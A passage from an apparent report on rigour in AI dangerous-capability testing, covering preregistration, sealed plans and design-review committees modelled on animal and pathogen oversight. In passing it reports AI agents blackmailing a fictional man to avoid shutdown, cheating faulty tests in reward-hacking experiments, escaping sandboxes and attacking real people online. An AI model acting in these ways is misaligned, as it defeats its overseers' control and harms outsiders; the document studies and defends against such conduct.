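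Reports also take fairly little work. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers often test and write up their models under intense time pressure, so they tried to write criteria that a team running a rigorous test could meet without much extra work. Many of the criteria take only a few sentences to meet. A team can wait to write those sentences until it knows which of its tests worked, whereas a plan may describe tests that the team later abandons.

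Publishing the method also lets outsiders catch problems that the testers could not have foreseen. OpenAI's o3 report gave results from the Virology Capabilities Test and stated that the model had to pick a single correct answer. o3 and the earlier model o1 both scored 59% in this format. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method when OpenAI's report came out, so a plan written before the test would probably have contained the same mistake.

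The Gemini report is a similar case. It compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with Google DeepMind's earlier models, which made it hard to tell how dangerous the scores were. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other published work and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error of their scores on the other three. However, the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six tests.

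Secrecy is another reason to wait. A detailed public plan for a hacking test could show attackers which weaknesses worry the developer, and test questions measure little once they get into a model's training data. A developer who reports after the test can use the results to decide what to remove. STREAM's arrangement for independent confirmation means readers don't have to rely on the developer's word alone. The need for secrecy is a good argument against publishing plans early, but a weak one against writing them early and keeping them private.

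### Designs that readers never see

Outsiders can criticize only the tests that appear in the report. Suppose a model can do 20% of some dangerous type of task, and the developer will treat it as safe if it scores below 15%. On a test with 50 tasks, the model would score below 15% by chance about 19% of the time. Now suppose the testers try eight equally reasonable versions of the test, with chance affecting each score independently, and report only the lowest score. The probability that the reported score is below 15% is then 1 − (1 − 0.19)^8, or a little over 80%.

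The report could describe the chosen version accurately, including its prompts, number of tasks and confidence interval, and still mislead readers. STREAM's criterion on testing conditions would help only if the testers mentioned the other seven versions. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that outsiders often won't be able to tell when a developer has ignored a criterion that applies only in some cases.

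This can happen even when the testers are honest. People find technical faults more easily in a test whose result surprises them. If a version gives an alarmingly high score, somebody will look for a leaked answer and may well find one. Nobody looks for a leak in the version with the comfortable score, so any leak there remains. The testers can later report truthfully that they dropped the high-scoring version because it was faulty.

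Repeating the test independently would expose some of these cases, but few people do it. In the coalition's audit, 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold about half the time. Dangerous-capability tests are even harder to repeat, because they often use private tasks or versions of the model that outsiders can't get.

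A report written after a test also comes too late to prevent harm from that test. Outsiders could not ask why the UK institute had allowed open internet access until after its agents had acted against real people. Somebody also has to notice a problem before reporting it, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident.

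## The case for registering the test plan in advance

The main argument for preregistration is that readers can compare the time-stamped plan with the report to see which analyses the testers fixed in advance and which they chose while looking at the data. Testers can still change the plan if they disclose and explain the change. Clinical researchers and psychologists have preregistered studies for years, but *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls the practice "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

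### How 20 comparisons produce a false finding

Developers often claim that a new model is safer than the last. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), this means the new model scored better on a particular set of tests, and the claim is only as sound as those tests.

Suppose a new model behaves identically to an older one, and a developer compares them on 20 independent kinds of misbehaviour. Each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a "significant" difference by luck. The chance of at least one false finding is then 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the developer reports only the differences that favour the new model, which make up half of the false findings, the chance of reporting at least one is still about 40%.

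Real comparisons tend to overlap, so the true figure is usually below 64%, but it can be far above 5%. A reader who knows there were 20 comparisons can correct for this by holding each to a stricter 0.25% threshold (5% divided by 20), which brings the overall chance back to just under 5%. A reader who sees only one comparison can't make that correction. A registered plan gives the number of planned comparisons, or names a single main comparison that keeps its 5% error rate.

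Researchers can choose a test design after seeing its results, and experiments on AI models make this problem worse because another attempt takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an initial number pull a later estimate towards it. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some versions showed stronger anchoring than is typical in people, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. Each version was defensible, so a researcher could have picked three models that happened to agree and presented the result as robust.

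Safety researchers have faced similar criticism. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report in which the UK's AISI faulted many tests of scheming (secretly working against the user or developer) for lacking hypotheses and control conditions. The article also discusses an Anthropic experiment in which models read a fictional man's emails, learned that he planned to shut them down and was having an affair, and sometimes blackmailed him. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and tried repeatedly. One researcher described closing off a model's other options; if it tried to email the chief executive, for instance, the team added a line to the prompt saying the chief executive was on a plane.

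Searching for scenarios that produce a behaviour is a reasonable way to learn whether a model will ever show it, but it can't measure how often. With a registered plan, a team could label the search as exploratory, stop changing the scenarios once they are finished, and then count how often the behaviour appears in new runs.

### PREP-Eval, from goals to final report

Carro and colleagues wrote PREP-Eval as a step-by-step protocol for any AI evaluation, with a task list for each step. It has six phases and two points at which the team registers something.

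| Phase | What the team writes down |
|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | Who will use the results and why; key terms; the exact model and version; the measure and how precise it must be; resources, constraints and required approvals; each risk to the project, with a fallback |
| 2. Evaluation design | Candidate methods with their strengths and limitations; the chosen method and the reasons for it; how the team will analyse the data and express uncertainty |
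| 3. Project plan | Stages, timeline, resources and expected outputs, after colleagues have commented. **The team registers phases 1 to 3 here, before collecting data.** |
| 4. Data collection | Pilot results and any changes they led to; the settings, version and errors of the full runs |
| 5. Data analysis | Results of the planned analysis; checks on its assumptions; any changes, with reasons |
| 6. Conclusions and review | Findings and their limits; what worked and what didn't; next steps; every departure from the plan. **The team registers the final report alongside the plan.** |

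The team can leave sensitive details out of the registered plan. They can keep it private, publish it, or share it with a review board or a trusted outside party. *Evaluation Cards* sets an earlier deadline and includes a question about whether a publicly verifiable plan existed before the developers finished building the test.

Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol by applying it to an earlier study, in which a team searched for prompts that made GPT-3 state obvious falsehoods. The model did so about 30% of the time on its own, and the team wanted prompts that would raise this above 70%. The prompts also had to be diverse, because the team would learn little about the model from 100 rewordings of one trick. When Carro and colleagues wrote out the success criteria, they noted that the team had no measure of diversity. A team that found this gap while planning could fix it before it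 had results, which would tempt it to choose whichever measure made its prompts look varied.

PREP-Eval's design phase comes close to a design record. In the payroll test, for example, the testers would have to list a simulated network, a set of written questions and an existing hacking benchmark as candidates, and explain their choice. The protocol warns against choosing a method just because it is popular, but it has teams compare methods on coverage, relevance and feasibility, not on hazard. The risks it suggests planning for are delays, lost funding, poor data and unclear results, which threaten the project rather than outsiders. A team could follow every step without asking whether its model might attack somebody's server, although it could easily add that question to the list of risks.

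Carro and colleagues designed the protocol mainly for small and medium-sized teams and doubt that it covers everything a large developer does with a new model. They also leave open who would receive the registrations and how to handle dangerous information in them.

### Recording what testers tried in pilots

A team might spend weeks trying prompts, choose the one with the most convenient results, and then register a plan that mentions only that prompt. Vaccaro proposes a template in which researchers state how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they used during development, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. The template is meant for behavioural experiments with AI agents, which have much in common with tests of a model's tendencies.

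Suppose the payroll testers try 15 prompts, with ten runs each, and the model's true success rate is 10% with every prompt. The chance that a given prompt produces no successes in ten runs is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance that at least one of the 15 makes the model look harmless is therefore 99.8%. If the testers register that prompt and run it again, the new runs should correct for this luck and show a success rate of about 10%.

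If the chosen prompt really is worse at drawing out the model's ability, it will keep producing low scores in fresh runs, and the registered result will look reliable. But a reader who knows that the testers dropped 14 other prompts can ask how those performed.

Researchers also use the template to record the full text of every prompt, the exact model version, the randomness settings, and the limits on tokens, time and retries. If another AI model grades the answers, they record that model's version and instructions too. They also state how they will count refusals, since this can change the result. Suppose a model refuses to start in 40 of 100 runs of a hacking test and succeeds in 12 of the other 60. Its success rate is 12% if refusals count as failures and 20% if they are excluded. Either rule could be reasonable, depending on the purpose of the test, but testers who decide after seeing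 both figures can pick the one they prefer.

Vaccaro allows plans that adapt to early results, as long as they state the rules for adapting. For example, researchers can commit to using harder questions if a pilot shows accuracy above 90%. For a hacking test, a similar rule might double the token limit if the model runs out of tokens in more than half of the pilot runs. Researchers also confirm that they have not started collecting data.

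### Registering a test for a model that doesn't exist yet

Anyone can run a released model privately, look at the results and then "register" a plan, so readers have to trust that the plan came first. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, by Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, describes a method that removes most of the need for that trust. Researchers finish their procedure on current models, register it along with a definition of which future models are eligible, and then run it on the first eligible model released. The definition has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a given model qualifies.

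The three researchers tested this on two tasks that they knew had nothing to find. In the first, a language model classified 100 scientific peer reviews as written by a person or by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available, so the researchers treated every "AI" label as a mistake. In the second, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change these people's diets, and the second day had fewer calories in about half of the pairs. The researchers ran 11 versions of each task with different prompts and settings, some with leading hints. They counted a false finding if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

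The researchers first tested 14 existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. On March 25, 2026, they registered the data, the 11 versions, the thresholds, the rules for unusable answers and the definition of eligible models. Six eligible models came out over the next nine weeks. xAI's Grok 4.20 was first, six days after the registration, so it provided the confirmatory result. The other five were exploratory follow-ups.

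Most false findings did not recur on the next model. Across all 20 models, 17 of 23 disappeared in the peer-review task (73.9%) and 32 of 44 in the diary task (72.7%). In the registered run, seven versions across the two tasks had produced a false finding on GPT-5.4, the last model before the registration, and only one did so again on Grok 4.20. However, GPT-5.4 was not on the registered list of pilot models. The last model on that list, GPT-5.3 Chat, had five false findings based on the published scores, and none recurred on Grok 4.20.

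Chance may explain much of this. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, 53 or more heads come up about 31% of the time. If a model's answers on the diary task behaved like coin tosses, a version that reached the threshold once would miss it on the next model about 69% of the time, which is close to the 72.7% in the study. The method is useful either way, because a result due to chance is as false as a rigged one. But the diary figures are weak evidence about how often a prompt that truly misleads one model will fail to mislead the next.

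Waiting for a new model without registering a plan would offer much less protection. Four of the six later models still produced a false finding in at least one version, so a researcher who was free to search could have found one. The wait is short, with a median of about ten days for a researcher who registers on a random day. Thomas and colleagues also added real effects to the diary data, and the next model detected them about as often as a second run of the same model did.

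Registering a test plan in advance suits AI developers well, because they know about their next model months before anyone else and could register a test while the model is still in training. For example, if OpenAI had registered the final version of its message-board test before GPT-6 Astra finished training, readers would know that OpenAI hadn't adjusted the test after seeing Astra's scores.

However, this study used models as tools to measure facts that stayed the same. In a safety test, the model is the thing being measured, so a result that disappears with the next model may reflect a real difference between the models. Prompts that worked well on an old model may also draw out less of a new one's ability, so the test would understate the danger. Testers could reduce that problem by registering how many hours and tokens they will spend on finding better prompts.

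### Registered experiments with thousands of agents

Researchers can register large experiments on AI misbehaviour in advance. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that it could pass only by breaking the rules. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

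Before each experiment, Vaid saved a written protocol in the project's repository. It fixed the design, the number of agents, the main outcome, the comparisons, the analysis code and an expected range for each result. Any later amendment included a date and a reason.

Vaid registered each experiment separately, which allowed earlier results to inform later plans. In one experiment, an honest agent's note in the shared record barely reduced copying. In another, a warning in the team chat cut the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. Vaid then registered an experiment that compared the two methods. Vaid planned a combined analysis of all the data only after the experiments, and therefore treats the registered tests within each experiment as the confirmatory results.

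The paper also reports results that complicate its account. Within a single conversation, seeing an accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating on the next problem to 70%, against 32% in the comparison group. But in large networks of agents, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it, a result that a less careful report might have left out.

Readers cannot yet check the registration, because Vaid will release the protocols only when the article is published. The experiments were also cheap and automated, and each agent had five tools and at most 20 tool calls. They show that registration is practical at this scale, but they were much less hazardous than a hacking test.

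*The Agent Knew* (2026), a study of unauthorised actions by AI agents, shows how quickly researchers can register plans. Its record lists 16 plans registered in just over three days. Half had no deviations, while one was amended eight times, each time before the researchers had the labels that the change affected.

### A sample registration

The invented registration below is for the payroll test. It combines fields from PREP-Eval and Vaccaro's template with a field for rejected designs.

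| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide whether the new model needs stricter hacking safeguards at release. The assumed attacker is a criminal with moderate skill and a budget of a few thousand dollars. |
| Model | The final training checkpoint, in its helpful-only version. Nobody has run it on this network. |
| Pilot history | We tried nine prompts and three token limits on two older models. We chose the prompt and limit with the highest success rate. |
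| Environment | Twelve simulated machines with no internet connection, plus saved copies of manuals and common tools. Hacking filters are off. A monitor for escape attempts is on. The full prompt, with a list of permitted machines, is attached. |
| Checks before starting | A person has completed the break-in by the intended route. A second person confirms that the machines are offline. |
| Runs and stopping | 200 runs of up to 20 million tokens each. The model may give up. All runs stop if the monitor detects contact with any outside machine. |
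| Main measure | The share of runs in which the model breaks into the payroll server and retrieves the string. Finding the string in a leftover file does not count. Refusals count as failures, and we will also report them separately. |
| Decision rule | 0–3 successes: standard safeguards. 4–16: inconclusive, so strict safeguards until a new registered test. 17 or more: strict safeguards. |
| Prediction | 10–30 successes. |
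| Exploratory work | Reading transcripts to find out which steps the model fails. |
| Designs considered and rejected | **Open internet.** More realistic, but the model could attack real computers. The saved manuals and tools should cover most of what it would look up. We may miss some ability as a result. **Another AI model simulating the servers.** Safer, but it can't show whether an attack would work on real software. **2,000 runs.** More precise, but with ten times as many chances of an escape. We would need this precision only if the result were close to 5%. **Hacking filters on.** This would mainly measure the filters. |
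| Changes | We will date each change and list the scores we had seen when we made it. |

The decision rule uses a 5% success rate as its threshold. In 200 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate lies entirely below 5% if there are three or fewer successes, and entirely above it if there are 17 or more. Ten successes would fall between these cutoffs, so the testers can't call that result reassuring after the fact.

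A time stamp doesn't make the reasons for a design good, but a colleague who reads the entry on rejected designs before the test might point out, for instance, that 100 runs would be enough.

### Public, delayed and sealed plans

Testers who want to keep a plan away from attackers and out of training data can delay its publication or seal it.

| | Before the test | After the test | Main weakness |
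|---|---|---|---|
| **Public** | Anyone can read the plan and suggest changes | Readers compare the plan with the report | Reveals methods and tasks |
| **Delayed** | A registry stores the plan and records the date | The registry publishes the plan when the delay ends | No public criticism before the test; the registry holds sensitive material |
| **Sealed** | The testers keep the plan and publish only a digital fingerprint | The testers release the plan, and anyone can check it against the fingerprint | No public criticism before the test; the testers may never release the plan |

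*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) used delayed registration in two parts. The researchers registered their data and selection rules before a pilot, and the final settings after it but before they saw any confirmatory data. The registry, the Open Science Framework, kept both parts private until the paper came out.

To seal a plan, testers save it as a file and run it through a public formula such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a string of 64 characters called a hash. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same hash. The testers publish the hash, and when they later release the plan, anyone can run the formula on it and check that the hashes match.

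If a plan is short or follows a standard form, an outsider might work out its contents by hashing many likely versions. To prevent this, testers add a long random string r to the plan before hashing it, publish SHA-256(r + plan), and release r with the plan later. Cryptographers call this a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives its two requirements: the published value must reveal nothing about the contents, and it must be practically impossible to produce different contents later that match it.

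A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since someone hashed it, but not when they hashed it, as *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) points out. Testers need an outside record to prove the date. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, obtained a standard digital timestamp and three more from OpenTimestamps, a service that anchors hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain. Panossian then decided which materials got which treatment using a random number that the US standards agency NIST had not yet generated when the plan was timestamped, so Panossian could not have written the plan to suit the assignment. The study met only 19 of its 108 criteria, and Panossian published the plan unaltered, including three statements that were no longer true.

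Some researchers also tie the plan to the test software. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026), the program won't start unless its files match the sealed ones. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), the main run's log records the version of the committed rules, which the researchers had saved 18 seconds before the run began. A similar startup check could stop a hacking test from starting with the wrong network settings, if the sealed files included those settings and the program checked them against the live machines.

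None of this shows that testers waited to look at their results. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) discloses that the plan was to evaluate nothing until all 60 training runs had finished, but the software evaluated each run as it finished. The hashes alone would not have revealed this.

Testers could also register 20 plans privately and publish only the one that worked, which would bring back the 64% chance of at least one false positive. Registries offer some protection. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and that the Open Science Framework makes every plan public after its delay ends. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for testing AI research agents, under which every confirmatory test uses up part of a fixed error budget once it starts, even if nobody finishes it. If a total budget of 5%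 were split evenly over five tests, each would have to meet a 1% standard, and abandoning one would not free its share for another attempt.

For a hacking test, a developer could combine these forms. It could publish the number of runs and the decision rule, seal the prompts and network details, and give the full plan to a government institute before the test. The institute could number each plan as it arrived, so that the developer couldn't quietly drop one. It could later check that the published report matched the plan.

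## The case for a committee that can reject a hazardous design

A government institute that received a hacking-test plan in advance could later check whether the developer had followed it, but it couldn't stop the test. Supporters of a design review committee want people outside the team to have the power to stop a test, and to use it when a less hazardous design would answer the same question.

The main argument for such a committee is that testers choose risks that other people bear. The UK institute made its test more realistic by giving its agents open internet access, but an open-source maintainer, whom nobody had asked, had to fend off one of the agents. Testers also work under time pressure and tend to follow common practice in their field, so they may overlook a safer design that an outsider would think of. Animal research raises a similar problem because the animals have no say either,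 and US law has required committees to oversee that research since the 1980s.

### Animal research committees in the United States

In 1985 Congress amended the Animal Welfare Act to require a committee at every research facility the act covers. The U.S. Code requires the facility's chief executive to appoint at least three members. At least one must be a veterinarian, and at least one other must have no connection with the facility apart from the committee. This outside member represents the wider community's interest in how the facility treats animals.

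The rules are in the eCFR's *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)*, a section of the online edition of US federal regulations. An investigator describes the proposed experiment in writing, including the species, the approximate number of animals, the reasons for using them and the steps to limit their pain. The committee can approve the parts that concern the animals, require changes, or withhold approval. If it withholds approval, it must give written reasons, and the investigator can respond. The facility's officials can block an experiment the committee has approved, but can't approve one it has refused.

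Any member can ask for a full meeting on a proposal, but if nobody does, the chair can assign it to a single qualified member. That person can approve it, require changes or send it to the full committee, but can't reject it alone. Members can't vote on experiments in which they have a conflicting interest. The committee has to approve significant changes to an experiment and review each experiment again at least every three years. It can suspend work that departs from the approved description.

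### The written search for alternatives

Before approving a procedure that may cause more than slight or momentary pain or distress, the committee must determine that the investigator has considered alternatives. People in this field usually sort them by the "three Rs", which William Russell and Rex Burch proposed in 1959. Replacement means using a less sentient species or something other than a live animal, such as a cell culture or computer model. Reduction means getting the same information from fewer animals, for instance through better statistical design. Refinement means changing the procedure or housing so that the animals suffer less, for instance with better pain relief.

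The regulation requires a written narrative of the methods and sources that the investigator used to determine that alternatives were not available. In guidance called Policy 12, the US Department of Agriculture asked that the narrative for a database search include at least the names of the databases, the date of the search, the years it covered, and the keywords or search strategy. The department has since rescinded the manual that contained this policy, according to the page *USDA-APHIS Animal Care Manual* from Norecopa, a Norwegian organisation that promotes the three Rs. Including the four details is therefore a familiar practice but not part of the binding rule.

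A committee member can use the details of an investigator's search to repeat it. An investigator who checks only one database may find nothing because it was the wrong one. In an example from the National Agricultural Library, which runs free searches for investigators, a search on immunology and chickens produces about 1,400 records across several databases but only 12 in one zoological database. The library also warns that the word "alternatives" often brings up irrelevant results, and suggests more specific terms, such as "organ-on-a-chip" for replacement or "sample size" for reduction.

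The Emory IACUC Office's *Brief on Alternative Searches and Duplications* (2023), written to train the university's committee members, recommends that researchers document their search for alternatives as they do it. It also stresses that the search is meant to inform the experiment's design. A researcher who has already settled on a design may search only for reasons to keep it.

The University of Maine's *Search for Alternatives to Painful/Distressful Procedures* is a form with a completed example, for an invented study in which researchers surgically implant tracking tags in mermaids. The researchers list the databases and keywords they used, the date of the search (February 21, 2018) and how far back it goes (1900). They then discuss two other ways to attach a tag. A tag pushed into the stomach may injure the mermaid or be regurgitated. An external tag can tear the skin, fall off or slow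 the mermaid down. The university wants researchers to explain why the alternatives won't work, not to describe the chosen method again. Researchers who find a workable alternative can still argue against using it, but the committee may judge their explanation inadequate.

The researchers in the mermaid example state that implanted tags are essential and then compare ways of attaching them, but they never discuss tracking mermaids without tags. A committee for AI tests should watch for the same gap. For example, a hacking team could compare three ways of connecting its agents to the internet without asking whether the agents need a connection.

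Under Policy 12, researchers in very specialised fields could consult experts instead of searching databases, but the USDA told committees to examine the experts' evidence closely. An expert in immunology, for example, might know little about how to produce antibodies without live animals. AI testers would probably have to rely on experts more often, because much of what is known about safer test designs is in incident reports and software documentation, or hasn't been written down. The same warning would apply, since a skilled hacker may not know much about building a realistic copy of the internet.

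### Having to consider an alternative and having to use it

The U.S. Code requires the investigator to consider alternatives to any procedure likely to cause pain or distress, but it does not expressly require the investigator to use one. It also bars the Secretary of Agriculture, with limited exceptions, from making rules about the design of actual research. Under the regulation in the eCFR, committees likewise generally can't prescribe research methods or set standards for research design. A US committee can therefore refuse to approve a painful procedure, but it isn't supposed to design the experiment. In practice the line must be hard to draw, because a committee that requires a change as a condition of approval is influencing the design.

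It is also unclear how hard an investigator has to look for alternatives. APHIS (2015), the USDA agency that enforces the act, published a petition asking the agency to define "alternatives" and set standards for considering them. As of July 2026, the regulation on committees still had no such standards beyond requiring the written narrative.

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) goes further. Under Article 4, member states must ensure that, "wherever possible", researchers use a scientifically satisfactory method without live animals. Article 13 is firmer and forbids a procedure on live animals if EU legislation recognises a way to obtain the result without them. When researchers do need animals, they must favour procedures that are most likely to give satisfactory results and that use the fewest animals, the species least able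 to suffer and the least painful methods.

The firm rule only applies to alternatives that EU law already recognises. A promising new method without that recognition falls under the softer "wherever possible" rule. The directive therefore also provides for a reference laboratory to help validate alternatives. An AI version would need some organisation, perhaps a standards agency such as NIST, to declare that a particular simulated network is good enough to answer a particular question. Until then, a rule modelled on Article 13 would not exclude any AI test.

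The directive also requires a public authority, or another body designated by the member state, to approve each project before it starts. The authority weighs the expected benefits against the harm to the animals, so it can refuse a project even when there is no alternative. Some AI tests may likewise have no safer version and still not be worth running. The US regulation has no comparable requirement to weigh benefits against harm, although it requires the committee to determine that procedures will avoid or minimise pain.

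What counts as an alternative also depends on how the researchers describe their goal. Under Policy 12, a method that could not achieve the goals of the research did not count as an alternative. That is reasonable, but researchers can state a goal so narrowly that no other method qualifies. For example, a sealed network may be an alternative to the open internet if the payroll team wants to know whether its model can break into the fictional company, but it can't be one if the team wants to know how the model would break in while using the open internet.

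The committee could require the team to state which decision depends on the test, such as whether to release the model with stricter safeguards. The team would then have to explain how the more hazardous design could lead to a different decision than a less hazardous design would. If the committee accepted every test's goal as written, it would rarely find a reason to reject a design.

### Rules for dangerous pathogens

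A painful animal experiment will certainly cause some harm, and a committee can estimate how much. An AI test is more like an experiment with a dangerous virus. The experiment will probably harm nobody, but it could harm many people if the virus escapes.

In 2017, the US health department adopted a framework for funding research that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. A proposal had to meet eight criteria, including that no feasible and equally effective method could answer the same question with less risk. A group in the department reviewed each proposal and advised the agency that would fund it.

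This criterion is stricter than the US animal rule, because considering a safer method is not enough to meet it. But it includes the words "equally efficacious", so a safer method that gives slightly less information would not rule out the riskier one. An AI committee would often run into this problem, because a simulated internet will rarely be exactly as informative as the real one. The committee would probably need a looser standard, such as whether the safer test is informative enough for the decision at hand.

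In 2024 the US government issued a broader policy that combined this oversight with its rules for other biological research open to misuse. The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order calling for officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also directed agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities, until the revised policy or its replacement was ready.

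The National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of biomedical research, proposed a separate biosafety policy in August 2026. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover laboratory work with a wide range of biological hazards at any institution that receives NIH money. Each institution would need a biosafety committee with at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. The committee, or members acting for it, would have to approve work before it began. Some work with new or unfamiliar organisms would also need NIH's approval.

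These committees would mainly judge containment. They would assess the laboratory, its procedures and its staff's training, and could require stronger protection. The draft has no explicit test of whether a less risky experiment would answer the same question. A similar committee for AI would inspect the payroll team's sandbox but might not ask why the team wanted an internet connection. Even so, such an inspection could have revealed the live connection behind Anthropic's incidents.

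The NIH draft would also require institutions to notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours or as soon as they learned of them, send a full report within 30 days, and publish it with any necessary redactions. Institutions could report near misses confidentially to a national centre, and NIH would not use those reports for enforcement unless there had been an infection or a release into the environment.

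An AI version of this system could have alerted other testers when OpenAI's agents began misusing the package server in May 2026. But a warning may not be enough, since the UK institute's agents began acting against real people and organisations four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. A committee with the power to reject a design could have required the institute to respond to that disclosure before continuing.

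NIH can impose these conditions because it provides the money. Most leading AI developers don't depend on research grants, so a government would need a law, a condition in its contracts with them, or their voluntary agreement. The Animal Welfare Act is a better precedent because it also applies to private companies' laboratories.

### The three Rs in a hacking test

In animal research, the three Rs protect the subjects of the experiment. An AI committee would apply them to protect people outside it.

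Replacement would mean using simulated systems in place of real ones, or using no live system at all. For example, testers who load software packages onto the machines beforehand don't need a server connected to the outside. Replacement may be easier for AI than for animal research in one respect, because testers can copy software exactly, while a cell culture is only a partial model of a living body. But an AI model may recognise that it is in a copy and behave differently.

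Reduction would mean fewer runs, fewer agents or smaller token budgets. A committee could have asked OpenAI how many agents it needed for a reliable score and whether they had to run at the same time.

Refinement would mean running the same kind of test in a way that makes harm less likely or easier to stop. The testers could add a live monitor, list the permitted targets, give each agent its own server, or let the model give up on a task. They could also remove impossible tasks, which METR identified as one cause of the OpenAI incident. Several of these changes would make the test safer and its results more accurate, so the testers would have little reason to object.

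### A sample alternatives statement

The invented statement below is for a version of the payroll test in which the model has to find its own tools and information.

Can the model break into the payroll server if it has to look up information and find its own tools? The answer will help determine whether the model needs stricter hacking safeguards at release.

On November 16, 2026, we searched our archive of earlier tests, the documentation of six public hacking benchmarks, and published incident reports. The search covered January 2024 to November 2026. Our search terms were "cyber range", "simulated internet", "package mirror", "offline copy" and "outgoing traffic". We also consulted a network engineer from outside the team.

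| Option | What we would learn | What could go wrong | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sealed network.** No outside connection; manuals and common tools are saved on the machines | Whether the model can break in when it already has the usual tools | A set-up mistake could leave a live connection. The model might fail only because we left out a tool. | **Keep as stage 1**, with 200 runs. If the model succeeds in 17 or more, it needs strict safeguards and we will stop there. |
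| **Replica internet services.** Copies of a package registry, a code-sharing site and a large set of web pages, plus email accounts that a program answers; no outside connection | Whether the model can find and adapt its own tools, and whether it tries to deceive people or publish malicious code | The model might notice that the services are copies. Agents could use a shared service to communicate. The copies will take three weeks to build. | **Keep as stage 2**, to run only if stage 1 does not settle the question. |
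| **Short list of permitted sites.** Read-only access to four real websites through a gateway | Much the same as with replicas, but with current and complete material | The model could break through the gateway, or find a way to post on or attack a permitted site. | **Drop.** We can copy the material the day before. We will reconsider if missing pages cause more than a tenth of the failures in stage 2. |
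| **Open internet** | How the model would act with everything a real attacker can use | The model could attack real people and companies. We also could not repeat the test exactly, because websites change. | **Drop.** The added realism is unlikely to change our decision about safeguards, and the people at risk have not agreed to take part. |

Testing in two stages is a form of reduction. If the model breaks in often enough on the sealed network, the team already knows that it needs strict safeguards, and a more realistic test would add risk without changing the decision. If the model rarely broke in, the result would be less informative, because it might have succeeded with better tools. The team would then have a good reason to build the replicas.

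The team could also use past tests to estimate the risk of using the open internet. At the UK institute, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, they would do so in about 16 of 200 runs. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and if the new model behaved similarly, the figure would be about 42. These estimates are rough, since a different task could produce far more or far fewer attacks, but the committee could weigh them against the added realism.

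A committee might approve stage 1 on condition that someone outside the team confirms the machines are offline. For stage 2, it might require a separate copy of the services for each run, so that agents couldn't use them to communicate. It might also challenge the team's reasons. For example, a member might know of an existing set of replica services that would save three weeks' work, or might doubt that programmed email replies are realistic enough to show whether the model would deceive people.

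Developers could publish a summary instead of the whole statement. EU countries publish a short, anonymous summary of each approved animal project, covering its aims, its expected harms and benefits, and how it complies with the three Rs. A similar summary of the payroll test could explain why the team rejected the open internet without revealing how its network was built or which attacks it was testing.

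### Which tests would need full approval

One problem with requiring approval is delay. The European Union gives authorities up to 40 working days to decide on an animal research project, and 15 more if it is complex. Forty working days is eight weeks, and OpenAI designed, built and ran its bait test in the eight weeks after the Hugging Face attack. If a developer waited that long for approval of each test, the results might come too late to be useful.

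Existing systems avoid some of this delay by giving low-risk work a lighter review. A US animal committee can assign a proposal to one member. EU countries can approve several routine projects together if one organisation runs them with established methods. Under the NIH draft, one person or a small group could approve lower-risk experiments, then report the approval to the full committee.

An AI committee could work similarly. Written questions about hacking would need no approval, because the model would have nothing to attack. One reviewer could approve a test in a sealed sandbox once somebody had confirmed the isolation and switched on a monitor. The full committee would consider tests with any live connection, tests that let many agents share a server, and tests of models that had already escaped from a sandbox. It could also approve a standard test environment once and let teams reuse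 it, as long as they didn't change the features that made it safe.

Significant changes would also need approval. Under a rule like the one for US animal research, OpenAI's rebuilt package server would probably have counted as a significant change, and the company would have had to explain to people outside the team why it was keeping the same basic layout. The UK institute would have had to explain why it was leaving out its usual network controls.

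The Anthropic case is harder, because the team would have told the committee in good faith that the machines were offline. The committee would have helped only if it had asked for proof. A rule requiring a connection check before every run would have worked without a committee.

### Proposals for AI and what developers have now

McCaslin and colleagues' advice on uplift studies and NAAIMES's definition of preregistration both provide for review before a test, but neither requires reviewers to reject a hazardous test when a safer one would do.

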